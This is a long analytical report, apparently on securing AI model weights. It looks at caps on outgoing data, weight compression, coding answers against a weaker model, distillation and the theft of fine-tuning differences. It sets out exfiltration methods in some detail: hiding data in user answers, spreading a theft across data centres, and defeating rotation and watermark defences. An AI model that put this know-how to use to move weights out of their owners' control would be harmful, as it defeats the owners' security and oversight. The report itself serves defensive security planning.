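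The next table puts these sizes into the formula from Brown and colleagues, for the same 1.8-trillion-parameter model and text-only service.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Days to steal | Chance of success | Evidence that the model still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 0.2% | Original precision |
| 4.5 | 1.0 TB | 1,690 | 18% | Developers release models this way |
| 2.13 | 480 GB | 800 | 45% | Trillion-parameter models, with some losses (Dadgarnia and colleagues) |
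| 1.15 | 260 GB | 430 | 65% | One 1.5-billion-parameter model (Brown and colleagues) |
| 0.5 | 113 GB | 188 | 83% | Clear losses at 0.58 bits in the same small model |
| 0.1 | 23 GB | 38 | 96% | Weight error only |

Releasing a model at 4 bits lowers the compression ratio but does not make the theft harder, because the thief has to send the same number of bits after compression whichever version he starts from. The original format matters more to the company. If it caps outgoing data based on the size of a 16-bit file, it may overestimate the time a theft would take by a factor of about eight, compared with about two for a 4.5-bit file. Tests on the largest models suggest that a company should plan for 2 bits per parameter, and a cautious one for 1.

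### A constant factor

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expected an intruder to compress the weights by "some constant factor". A company can offset this by lowering its cap on outgoing data in proportion. For a theft of Kimi K3 to take two years, the cap would have to be 2.1 GB a day for the file as released, 1.0 GB a day at 2.13 bits per weight, and 0.24 GB a day at half a bit per weight.

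Compression also weakens a cap meant only to delay theft. If the thief can shrink a 1 TB file 4-fold, a cap of 70 GB a day gives defenders three and a half days to respond instead of two weeks. The company then has to lower the cap to about 18 GB a day or respond four times faster.

A company can lower its cap on outgoing data only as far as its customers' needs allow, but it can also compress that data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text is generally easier to compress than weights, which would let a company tighten the cap by more than a thief can shrink the model. A footnote in the paper cites work by Brown and Mazeika as research in the other direction.

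A lower cap mainly hinders a thief who takes over the whole connection. The thief in the worked example instead hides 600 MB a day in the answers sent to 100 million users, which is 0.02 percent of the roughly 3 TB of text they receive. Lowering the cap would barely affect this second thief unless it also reduced the room for hidden data in each answer. Identity checks on accounts and replaying answers would address the problem more directly.

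### The cost of repair

A damaged copy is useful only to someone who can retrain it. Repairing Qwen2-1.5B this way took 1 billion tokens, about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion it was originally trained on. If the same share were enough for a model trained on 32 trillion tokens, a thief would need about 4.6 billion.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Training a model like Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on about 5 billion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which a hundred modern AI chips could do in about a day. But holding a model of that size in memory during training would probably take several hundred chips, which would rule out a small criminal group but not a state or a large company.

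Suitable data may be harder to get than chips. Brown and colleagues repaired their models with public text and public examples of instructions and answers. A frontier model's most valuable abilities often come from later training on private data, and public text might not restore them if compression has damaged them. But a thief with a partly working model could train it on its own output. No one has published an attempt to repair a frontier-scale model compressed to 1 bit per parameter.

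A thief also has to compress the weights before transferring them, on machines that the company may be watching. Brown and colleagues leave this step out of their formula and note that defenders might detect it. The method of Dadgarnia and colleagues processes the model in parts, but it temporarily needs extra memory two to five times the size of the part it is working on.

### Making the weights harder to steal

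Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves. The most direct is to train a model so that it compresses badly. Patterns shared between weights make them easier to compress, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a further 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between rows of weights. The compressed weights were 3 to 10 percent larger as a result. If that carried over to the worked example, the 188 days would become 193 to 206.

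A larger effect may be hard to achieve without harming the company. Much of the saving comes from the model's tolerance of errors in its weights, and companies rely on the same tolerance when they quantize models to cut costs.

Greenblatt also proposed regularly rearranging the weights as a defence. Brown and colleagues credit the idea to Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, and tested a version that rotates parts of the network. They found it weak on its own because some mathematical properties of the weights stay the same through every rotation, and an attacker can use them to convert pieces stolen on different days into a common form.

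The researchers converted one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way, put it into a smaller model and had it working after a few tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence does provide some protection. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion about 50 percent less accurate but lowered the MMLU score by 6 percent, and the researchers thought a skilled attacker could filter the noise out. Compression weakens the defence further, because a small complete copy is easier to hide inside the network.

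Brown and colleagues favour the third defence, a forensic watermark. The company makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the data centre that held the copy. If the stolen model turns up, the company can read the message and work out where the theft happened. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

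The watermark test was much milder than the theft described in the rest of the paper. Repairing the small model took 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the watermark test used, and the reported test did not include heavy compression, which could erase changes as small as the watermark's. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Even a durable watermark does not slow the transfer, and the company can read it only if it obtains the stolen weights, which a government running the model in secret would be unlikely to allow.

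## How much output must leave compared with the size of the weights

A company can answer a thief's compression by lowering its cap, but only down to the traffic its customers need. If the cap exactly matches that traffic and a thief takes over the whole connection, the theft takes

days = size of the weights ÷ output per day

If customers receive 10 TB a day, a 1 TB model has less than two and a half hours of protection.

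This is the worst case, because the thief would crowd out every paying customer. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for a day. Rinberg agreed that someone would, and said the figure is easy to scale because a thief who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long.

### The argument from training costs

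In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that the ratio would be favourable for a company's best model because of how companies divide money between training and running models. If a model processes vastly more text in use than it was trained on, running it costs far more than training it did, and the company would probably have done better to spend more on training and sell a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected the text a top model processes over its lifetime to be at most ten or a hundred times its training text, and perhaps less than its training text.

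Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to this ratio, with 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, although the rule comes from research on models that use all their parameters on every token.

By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token and running the model takes two. A company therefore spends equal amounts of computing on both when the model handles three times as many tokens in use as in training, which is 60 per parameter. If a tenth of those are output, the model writes six tokens per parameter, or 12 bytes at two bytes per token. At 16 bits, the weights take up 2 bytes per parameter, so lifetime output would be roughly six times the size of the file. Quantizing the model to 4 bits to make it cheaper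 to run would worsen the ratio to 24.

Greenblatt expected mixtures of experts to improve the ratio, since they may have more parameters for the same running cost. Kimi K3, for example, has 27 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. The argument fails for cheaper models, which companies train on more text than the rule recommends to save on running costs. Greenblatt's example was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such models generate far more tokens per parameter, so a cap protects them less.

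### A book for every person on Earth

To apply the argument to a future GPT-6, Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4 would compress to about 1 TB and that each new generation would use 100 times as much training compute, with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. GPT-5 would then take up 10 TB and GPT-6 100 TB. Greenblatt also supposed that GPT-6 would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all.

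At two bytes per token, all the text the model outputs in its lifetime takes up 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt hoped that compression could reduce this to 0.1 bits per token, or 10 TB in total. If the connection could carry only that much, a thief who controlled all of it for the model's entire life would get a tenth of the weights.

In a later addition to the post, Greenblatt checked the number of tokens another way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt guessed that GPT-4 produced a tenth of them, or about 2 trillion tokens in six months, and that output would grow tenfold with each generation. That gives 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6, a quarter of the first figure.

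### What companies report in 2026

OpenAI sells several models under the GPT-6 name, but their sizes are not public. Published token counts mostly cover APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave an intermediate figure of about 22 billion. The latest rate equals about 46 trillion tokens a day.

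Figures for other companies are older or smaller. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports about 8.6 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's API and more than 1 trillion for OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to over 300 models from different companies. By June 2026 OpenRouter was handling more than 3 trillion a day, according to *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (Asplund, 2026).

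These counts appear to include the questions and documents customers send, and the share that is output is a guess. Rinberg assumed that half was output, but said "likely fewer". A reader of Rinberg's post thought 10 percent was plausible, based on OpenRouter's numbers. Rinberg also surveyed about 20 people who work on AI safety about their own use, and their answers imply roughly 5 percent. Some of the output is reasoning that does not have to leave the building.

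If 10 percent of the tokens Google's API processed were output, it generated about 4.6 trillion tokens, or 9.2 TB, a day in October 2026. At that rate, generating Greenblatt's book for every person on Earth would take just under six months, so that part of the forecast was about right.

The forecast of 100 TB for the weights was much too high. The largest size that public statements imply is about 6 TB, for Grok-5. The next table compares six months of Google's API output with 3 TB, a guess at the size of a current top model.

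| | Greenblatt's GPT-6, with the books | Google's API, at the October 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 TB | 3 TB (guess) |
| Tokens written | 800 trillion | 840 trillion (if 10% of tokens are output) |
| Output at 2 bytes per token | 1,600 TB | 1,680 TB |
| Output ÷ weights | 16 | 560 |
| The same at 0.1 bits per token | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The figure of 560 is too high for any single model, because it counts the output of every model Google sells through the API, including small, cheap ones. If the best model produces a tenth of the total, as Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4, the ratio is 56 before compression and about a third after it. Both 56 and 560 are within the "few orders of magnitude" that Greenblatt allowed for, but at either ratio the plan depends on very strong compression. Without compression, 3 TB of weights equals about eight hours of Google's API output, or a little over three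 days of the best model's share.

Rinberg estimated, before most of these figures were available, that OpenAI produced about 1 TB of text a day. The estimate was based on OpenRouter's trillion tokens, with half counted as output, and on the assumption that OpenAI produced four times as much output. At two bytes per token this should come to 4 TB, but an error in converting tokens to bytes reduced it to 1 TB. Half was probably too high a share for output, which roughly cancels the error. If output made up 10 percent of OpenAI's 8.6 trillion API tokens a day, it would come to 1.7 TB. Leaving out ChatGPT, 1 TB is therefore a fair round number for late 2025, though it is probably too low now.

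### One server and a hundred

How well the size of the weights protects them depends on how fast output leaves, which increases with every server a company adds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give figures for DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. An AI chip running the model can generate up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate, and at two bytes per token, a server with 72 chips sends out about 1.4 MB a second, or 121 GB a day.

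| Servers | Output per day | Time to send 671 GB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 GB | 5.5 days |
| 10 | 1.2 TB | 13 hours |
| 100 | 12 TB | 80 minutes |
| 1,000 | 121 TB | 8 minutes |

Every server runs a copy of the same file, so each added server increases total output by the same amount, while a thief still has to copy only 671 GB. Serving more customers means letting more data out, which makes a limit on outbound data a weaker barrier to stealing the weights.

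The table assumes chips running at full speed. A service that answers each customer quickly gets fewer tokens out of every chip. At 1,000 tokens per second, the time for a hundred servers would be 13 hours instead of 80 minutes. Better chips shorten the time because they generate more text from the same weights.

A team that serves few customers can also have a poor ratio. Some organisations run a public model with a private adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model to their needs. Rinberg puts such adapters at 10 to 200 MB. If a team's traffic is 1 GB a day and its cap is set at that level, a thief could send out a 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours.

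### A cap for each site

A company that serves a model from several data centres can cap the output of each one separately. The reader who suggested 10 percent started from Google's total traffic in July 2025, about a quadrillion tokens a month, and arrived at 7 TB of output a day. The reader also guessed that this was spread over ten data centres, which gives 700 GB a day each. An intruder confined to one data centre would need more than four days to remove a 3 TB model, compared with about ten hours if all the traffic used a single connection.

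The reader updated the estimate by multiplying it by 16 for eight months of growth, and settled on 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day. Model weights in the same range would equal between 0.1 and 10 days of output. The growth factor was probably too high, because Google's API traffic only slightly more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If Google's total traffic has kept pace with its API since then, each of the ten sites would have been sending about 3 TB a day by October 2026, and a 3 TB model would take one day to send out at that rate.

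Capping each site's output separately does little against an intruder who breaks into every site and takes a different tenth of the file from each. Dividing traffic among sites therefore helps a company more the more independent the sites are. If they run the same software and trust the same administrators, one attack may compromise all of them.

### Images and video

Images are much larger than text. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, OpenAI's consumer product lead Adam Fry said in November 2026 that users were generating 1.5 billion images a week. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a test server generate one image every two seconds, its traffic peaked near 700 KB a second, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. At that size, ChatGPT's images would total 300 TB a day, more than 30 times the estimate for Google's API text. A cap high enough to allow that much output would also allow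 3 TB of weights to leave in about a quarter of an hour.

Video was less of a problem in the same tests, although each file is larger. Generating a five-second clip took so much computing that the server sent data only in occasional bursts.

Keeping the language model on separate servers, as Brown and colleagues suggested, would take the images off its connection. This works only if a different model generates the images. A model that writes and draws with the same weights has to send both text and images from the servers that hold those weights. Ordinary image formats can make the images several times smaller with little visible loss, but that would still leave tens of terabytes a day.

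### Coding text against a weaker model

Text can shrink much further, because a language model can predict most of it. In Greenblatt's two-data-centre plan, the inner side sends only what the weaker model held on both sides would not have guessed, using a technique from the 1970s called arithmetic coding. The cost of each token depends on the probability p that the weaker model gave it:

bits = log₂(1 ÷ p)

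Suppose a customer asks for the capital of Australia and the strong model answers "The capital is Canberra." The probabilities in the next table are invented.

| Token | Weaker model's probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 3.4 |

The weaker model gave "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", so encoding "Canberra" takes more than half of the total bits. The average is about 0.7 bits per token, compared with 16 bits for a token sent as a two-byte number.

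A single token cannot be sent on its own in 0.15 bits, so the coder encodes the whole answer as one number. It divides the range from 0 to 1 among all the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to "The", divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the last token. The final range is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.096 wide, and five binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. The outer data centre has the question and the same weaker model, so it can make the same divisions and identify each token by which part contains the number.

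Over many answers, the average number of bits needed per token depends on the randomness in the strong model's own choices and the difference between the two models' probabilities, which add together. Greenblatt thought a company might avoid much of the part due to randomness by having the outer side choose the random seed, so that both sides know it, but was unsure of the exact scheme. The part due to the difference shrinks if the company trains the weaker model to imitate the strong one, or trains the strong one to prefer short answers in words to which the weaker one assigns high probability.

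Fabien Roger ran a small test for the post with models from the open Pythia family. He trained a small model to imitate a larger one that always chose its most likely token, which removes the randomness. Encoding the larger model's output then took less than 1 bit per token, and even less when both models were larger. Greenblatt still thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to be predictable.

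At such low rates, a message's addressing information can take up more space than its content. Greenblatt imagined messages that each carry the next ten tokens of 128 different answers. At 0.1 bits per token, each message would hold 128 bits of content, while the addressing information on an ordinary internet packet takes at least 320 bits. The company would need its own, more compact format for messages between the two data centres.

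Both sides must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. The rounding differences that cause harmless mismatches when a verifier replays an answer are much more damaging here. After one wrong token, the receiver predicts the next one from the wrong text, and the rest of the answer can turn into nonsense. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes restarting the coder at regular intervals so that an error ruins only one block.

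### How far real answers shrink

The same paper measured how far arithmetic coding compresses real conversations between people and chatbots. The weaker model was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It reduced the text to 0.18 of its size as numbered tokens, or about 2.7 bits per token. Adding the right adapter from a set of ten, each trained for a topic such as business or role-play, lowered the ratio to 0.09, or about 1.35 bits per token.

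A program given only the customer's question picked the adapter for the right topic 55 percent of the time, but the average ratio was still 0.10 because even an adapter for the wrong topic helped. The ratio fell most for code, from 0.28 to 0.10, and reached 0.05 for role-play. On a second collection of conversations, the ratio with the right adapter was 0.10.

These results are more than ten times the 0.1 bits per token in Greenblatt's optimistic case. The comparison is a little unfair because Mistral-7B had not been trained to imitate the models that wrote the answers.

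A company can shrink its output further if customers will accept different wording. The researchers had Claude Opus, the largest of the three Anthropic models in the study, solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution "as succinctly as possible". The rewrites were about four times shorter, but losing predictable phrases such as "Step 1" made the text harder to predict, so the compressed size fell by about half. Compressing the rewrites gave a ratio of 0.039. Choosing the most compressible of ten attempts gave 0.034 with rewriting and 0.063 without it.

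Choosing the most compressible attempt changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The study did not measure whether the short answers were as clear or complete as longer ones, which matters to a customer who wants an explanation.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

The most extreme method sends out only ten bits instead of text. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three models, drafts an answer outside the cap and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own work, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus answers them from inside, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the cap because the inner side can run its own copy of Haiku to get the same ones. A typical Opus solution to a competition problem has 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so the ratio is 0.0006. For short programming tasks, it is about 0.004.

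Most of the time, however, the exchange did not correct a wrong answer. The next table covers problems that Opus solved and Haiku at first did not, and shows how many Haiku got right afterwards. The last column is from a control in which Haiku answered its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Opus answers | Haiku answers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
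| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The method therefore failed on 28 to 77 percent of these problems in the easier tests and on 62 to 93 percent in the harder ones. The best result comes from only 12 problems. The control did almost as well, and better on competition mathematics, which means much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, without any bits from Opus. Opus also had the correct solution while answering, which it would not have in real use.

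Haiku's questions often missed its actual mistake. On one algebra problem, they covered every step of its solution, and Opus confirmed each step, but the setup was wrong and no question covered it. On programming tasks, the questions were about style and unusual inputs instead of the error. Asking 100 questions instead of ten gave only small, inconsistent gains. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, success on the Python tasks rose to 51.5 percent, which suggests that better questions would help. Some answers would still be out of reach, such as the square root of 17 for a small model that cannot work it out and has only ten yes-or-no questions.

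### What this means in days

The next table applies the ratios to Rinberg's example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day, with the cap set equal to the size of the compressed traffic.

| Method | Ratio | Traffic per day | Days to send 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 TB | 1 |
| Weaker model alone | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 |
| Weaker model with topic adapters | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 |
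| Concise rewriting | about 0.03 | 30 GB | 33 |
| Yes-or-no questions, if they always worked | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 0.6 to 4 GB | 250 to 1,700 |

Rinberg's post uses rounder and mostly lower figures of 5, 10, 20 and 250 days. The first three rows are the most reliable because their methods work on ordinary conversations and preserve every word. The last two rows come from mathematics, code and science problems with definite answers, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to advice or creative writing.

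The last row is also far from achievable because the weaker model sometimes fails to recover the answer. Rinberg suggests that the strong model could notice these failures and send the full text instead. If the questions worked for 30 percent of answers and the rest went out at a ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.063. The transfer would then take 16 days, because the answers sent in full would make up nearly all of the traffic.

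The thief can also compress the weights, which reduces these gains. Shrinking a file stored at 4.5 bits per parameter fourfold cuts the theft from 11 days to under three. The company is still better off than if neither side compressed anything. If the 1 TB file is instead stored at 16 bits per parameter, the same thief could shrink it 14-fold, and the theft would take less than a day.

For a model sold to the public, compression that works today lengthens a theft from hours or a day to several days or perhaps two weeks. This helps a company that can detect a theft quickly, but it is far short of the two years that would make the theft pointless.

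### Models used only inside a company

The amount of output that must leave, relative to the size of the weights, can be much smaller when a model has no outside customers, as in the SL5 draft's main case, automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Most of the text such systems write would be reasoning, drafts and analysis that other systems inside the weight enclave can use.

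If outgoing data were capped at 1.4 GB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights would take two years. The cap would allow 700 million tokens a day as two-byte numbers, or nearly 8 billion if arithmetic coding compressed them to 9% of that size. That would be enough for almost 8,000 AI agents that each send a million tokens a day across the boundary. Google's API customers receive roughly 600 times as much.

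Even so, a hundred of the DeepSeek-R1 servers described above can write about 6 trillion tokens a day, so only one token in 800 could leave the enclave. This seems achievable if the enclave sends out finished programs and summaries of results. It is harder if agents work step by step, because the draft has AI systems run their experiments outside the enclave, and every command and every revised line of code would then have to cross the boundary. The results are incoming data, so they do not count towards the cap. The high-level plans that the draft suggests would avoid most of this traffic but would leave the details to weaker models.

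## Whether something smaller than the full weights is enough

With transfers capped at 1.4 GB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights would take about two years, but a thief may not need the full weights. He might settle for a smaller model trained on the strong model's answers, the difference between the strong model and one he already has, or a description of how the company built the strong model. Each of these can be far smaller than a terabyte.

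### Training on the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to write the same answers token by token. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When a rival does it, the data leaving the building is ordinary answers to a paying customer, which the cap has to allow. Replaying the answers on a trusted machine would not detect it either, because the server sent exactly what the model wrote.

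The best measurements come from a company that distilled its own model. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train six smaller models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 samples with an average of 5,355 tokens each:

804,745 × 5,355 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB

That is 1.3 percent of R1's 671 GB. Mathematics and code made up 92 percent of the tokens. About 200,000 of the samples covered other subjects, such as writing and translation, and came largely from the data used to train an earlier DeepSeek model.

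The next table shows the percentage scores of five of the students and of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering.

| Model | Size at 16 bits per parameter | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 14 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
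| Student, 14 billion | 28 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 64 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion | 140 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not public | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the mathematics competition, so the 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of a teacher with 21 times as many parameters. To see how much the teacher's answers contributed, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without them, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, that model scored only 47.0 percent.

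The 8.6 GB supplied only part of the student models' abilities, however. DeepSeek started with open models from Alibaba and Meta that could already write and program, and used the samples to train them to reason at length. The samples also included R1's full reasoning, and companies often hide their models' reasoning from customers.

### The 2026 campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gives no token counts, so the next table assumes an answer length of either 1,000 tokens or 5,355 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's training set.

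| Company | Exchanges | Data at 1,000 tokens each | Data at 5,355 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 GB | 139 GB |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 7 GB | 36 GB |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Total | 16.6 million | 33 GB | 177 GB |

Even the higher total is less than 200 GB. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, that much data could leave in less than two days, and the companies had much longer. The accounts averaged about 700 requests each, which is not unusual for a business customer.

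Anthropic found the campaigns by examining who sent requests and what they requested. Accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. The company has since tightened identity checks and built programs that search for such patterns, and these defenses, like the original detection, don't depend on the volume of outgoing data.

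Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Greenblatt proposed keeping the model's reasoning inside the data centre to reduce outgoing traffic, and these attempts to obtain it give a company a second reason to do so.

Distillation also weakens the argument that a thief has to start again whenever a company replaces its best model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The answers it had already collected from the old model were still good training data, but a thief who had copied only half of the old weights file by then would have had nothing usable.

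### How much distillation explains

People close to the matter disagree about how much a rival can gain from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

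Anthropic's position falls between these. It writes that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An article at Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, a claim both sides could accept. Neither side has published a measurement, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it is a competitor and supports limits on chip exports to China.

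DeepSeek's experiments give some support to each view. The 32-billion-parameter model scored about 26 points higher when trained on a teacher's answers than with reinforcement learning alone. But R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter forerunner of R1, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the same competition through reinforcement learning, using simple automatic checks instead of a teacher. Distillation therefore seems to explain strong small models better than strong large ones. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

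Distillation can require very little data. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. At 5,355 tokens each, those answers would take up 54 MB. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

### Distilling inside the data centre

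An intruder who controls the servers could also train a student model there and send it out. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to hide, because it would occupy many chips for some time and perhaps only some of the chips would have the connections that training needs. The intruder would also have to set up a whole training run, and anyone able to do that could instead steal the company's training code and use it on their own chips. Greenblatt concluded that the method was not clearly easier than training a model from scratch, unless chips had become extremely scarce. American export controls may create such a shortage for Chinese companies.

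Training a student model like DeepSeek's now looks easier to hide than Greenblatt expected. One pass through 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Roughly 30 modern AI chips could do that in a day. But an intruder has little reason to train the student on site, because the student takes up 64 GB and its training text only 8.6 GB. He can generate the answers on site, including the hidden reasoning, and train the student elsewhere.

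Greenblatt's argument still holds for a student model with the breadth of a frontier model. Training one from scratch would take trillions of tokens, and one trillion tokens take up 2 TB, more than the Kimi K3 file, so the text may be larger than the teacher's weights. Distillation does save bytes when a thief only wants to add a few skills to a model he already has.

### Sending only the difference

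Sometimes the thief already has a close relative of the model he wants. Many organisations adapt a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large grid of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin grids:

W′ = W + A × B

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. This is why the adapters in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* are only 10 to 200 MB.

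Adapters can be much smaller still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, on top of a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2 percent, and training every parameter raised it to 55.2. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 76 to 91 percent on school mathematics, is less certain because the paper's results table lists the untrained model at 88.2 percent.

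The 26 bytes adjust a model that already has most of the mathematical skill, which could not itself fit in so little space. An update this small works only with reinforcement learning. Training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which records whether the answer was right, while a model that learns from a worked solution also has to absorb its irrelevant details. They also found that larger models need smaller updates to get most of the benefit.

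Developers who do not use adapters usually let training change any parameter. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the parameters effectively unchanged. Between DeepSeek's V3 base model and R1-Zero the figure was 86 percent, so a thief with the base would need the other 14 percent. Recording which parameters changed takes at least 0.58 bits per parameter on average, if the changes are scattered at random, and each new value takes 16 bits:

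(0.58 + 0.14 × 16) × 671 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 237 GB

At 237 GB, the changes take up less than a fifth of the 1.34 TB needed for the whole model at 16 bits. But rounding all of R1-Zero to 2.13 bits per parameter would give a file of only 179 GB, and the thief would not need the base model. The thief could also round the changes, so 237 GB is not the minimum. However, Mukherjee and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 0.00001, so an exact copy would need more data. Training on worked examples left only 6 to 15 percent of the parameters unchanged, so a file of those changes would be much larger.

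### Updates from one step to the next

Full models differ least between consecutive steps of reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the stored values stay the same at each step. This cuts the data needed to send an exact update of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB.

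The reason is rounding. The common 16-bit format can register a change only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 has to change by about 0.00004, while a typical step in this kind of training changes it by 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small steps add up, and the 16-bit value changes only after many of them.

Savings vary in other systems. The compressed updates in *AReaL-DTE* (2026) were 2.5 to 2.9 GB for a 30-billion-parameter model whose full file was about 44.5 GB. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the values changed per step in six models, and cites another system whose average update was 22 GB, or 1.98 percent of a checkpoint of about 1.1 TB.

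A thief who already has a copy could use such updates to keep it current, but would need only the net change between two releases. The updates matter more to a company that wants to train at several sites under a cap. At 22 GB per step, a run of 10,400 steps like R1-Zero's would send about 230 TB across the boundary, which is still far too much for a cap of 100 GB a day.

### When the thief has the base

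The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights is worth stealing only if the thief has that exact base model. This is easiest when the base is public. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download. If a company's own contribution to such a product is an adapter, the file is so small that its size gives almost no protection against theft.

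The developer of a closed model is better protected because outsiders do not have the base, so a thief has to take the whole file at least once. If he succeeds, the cap gives less protection to every later model the company trains from that base. The company can restore the barrier by training a new base from scratch, since the difference between two unrelated models is about as large as a full model.

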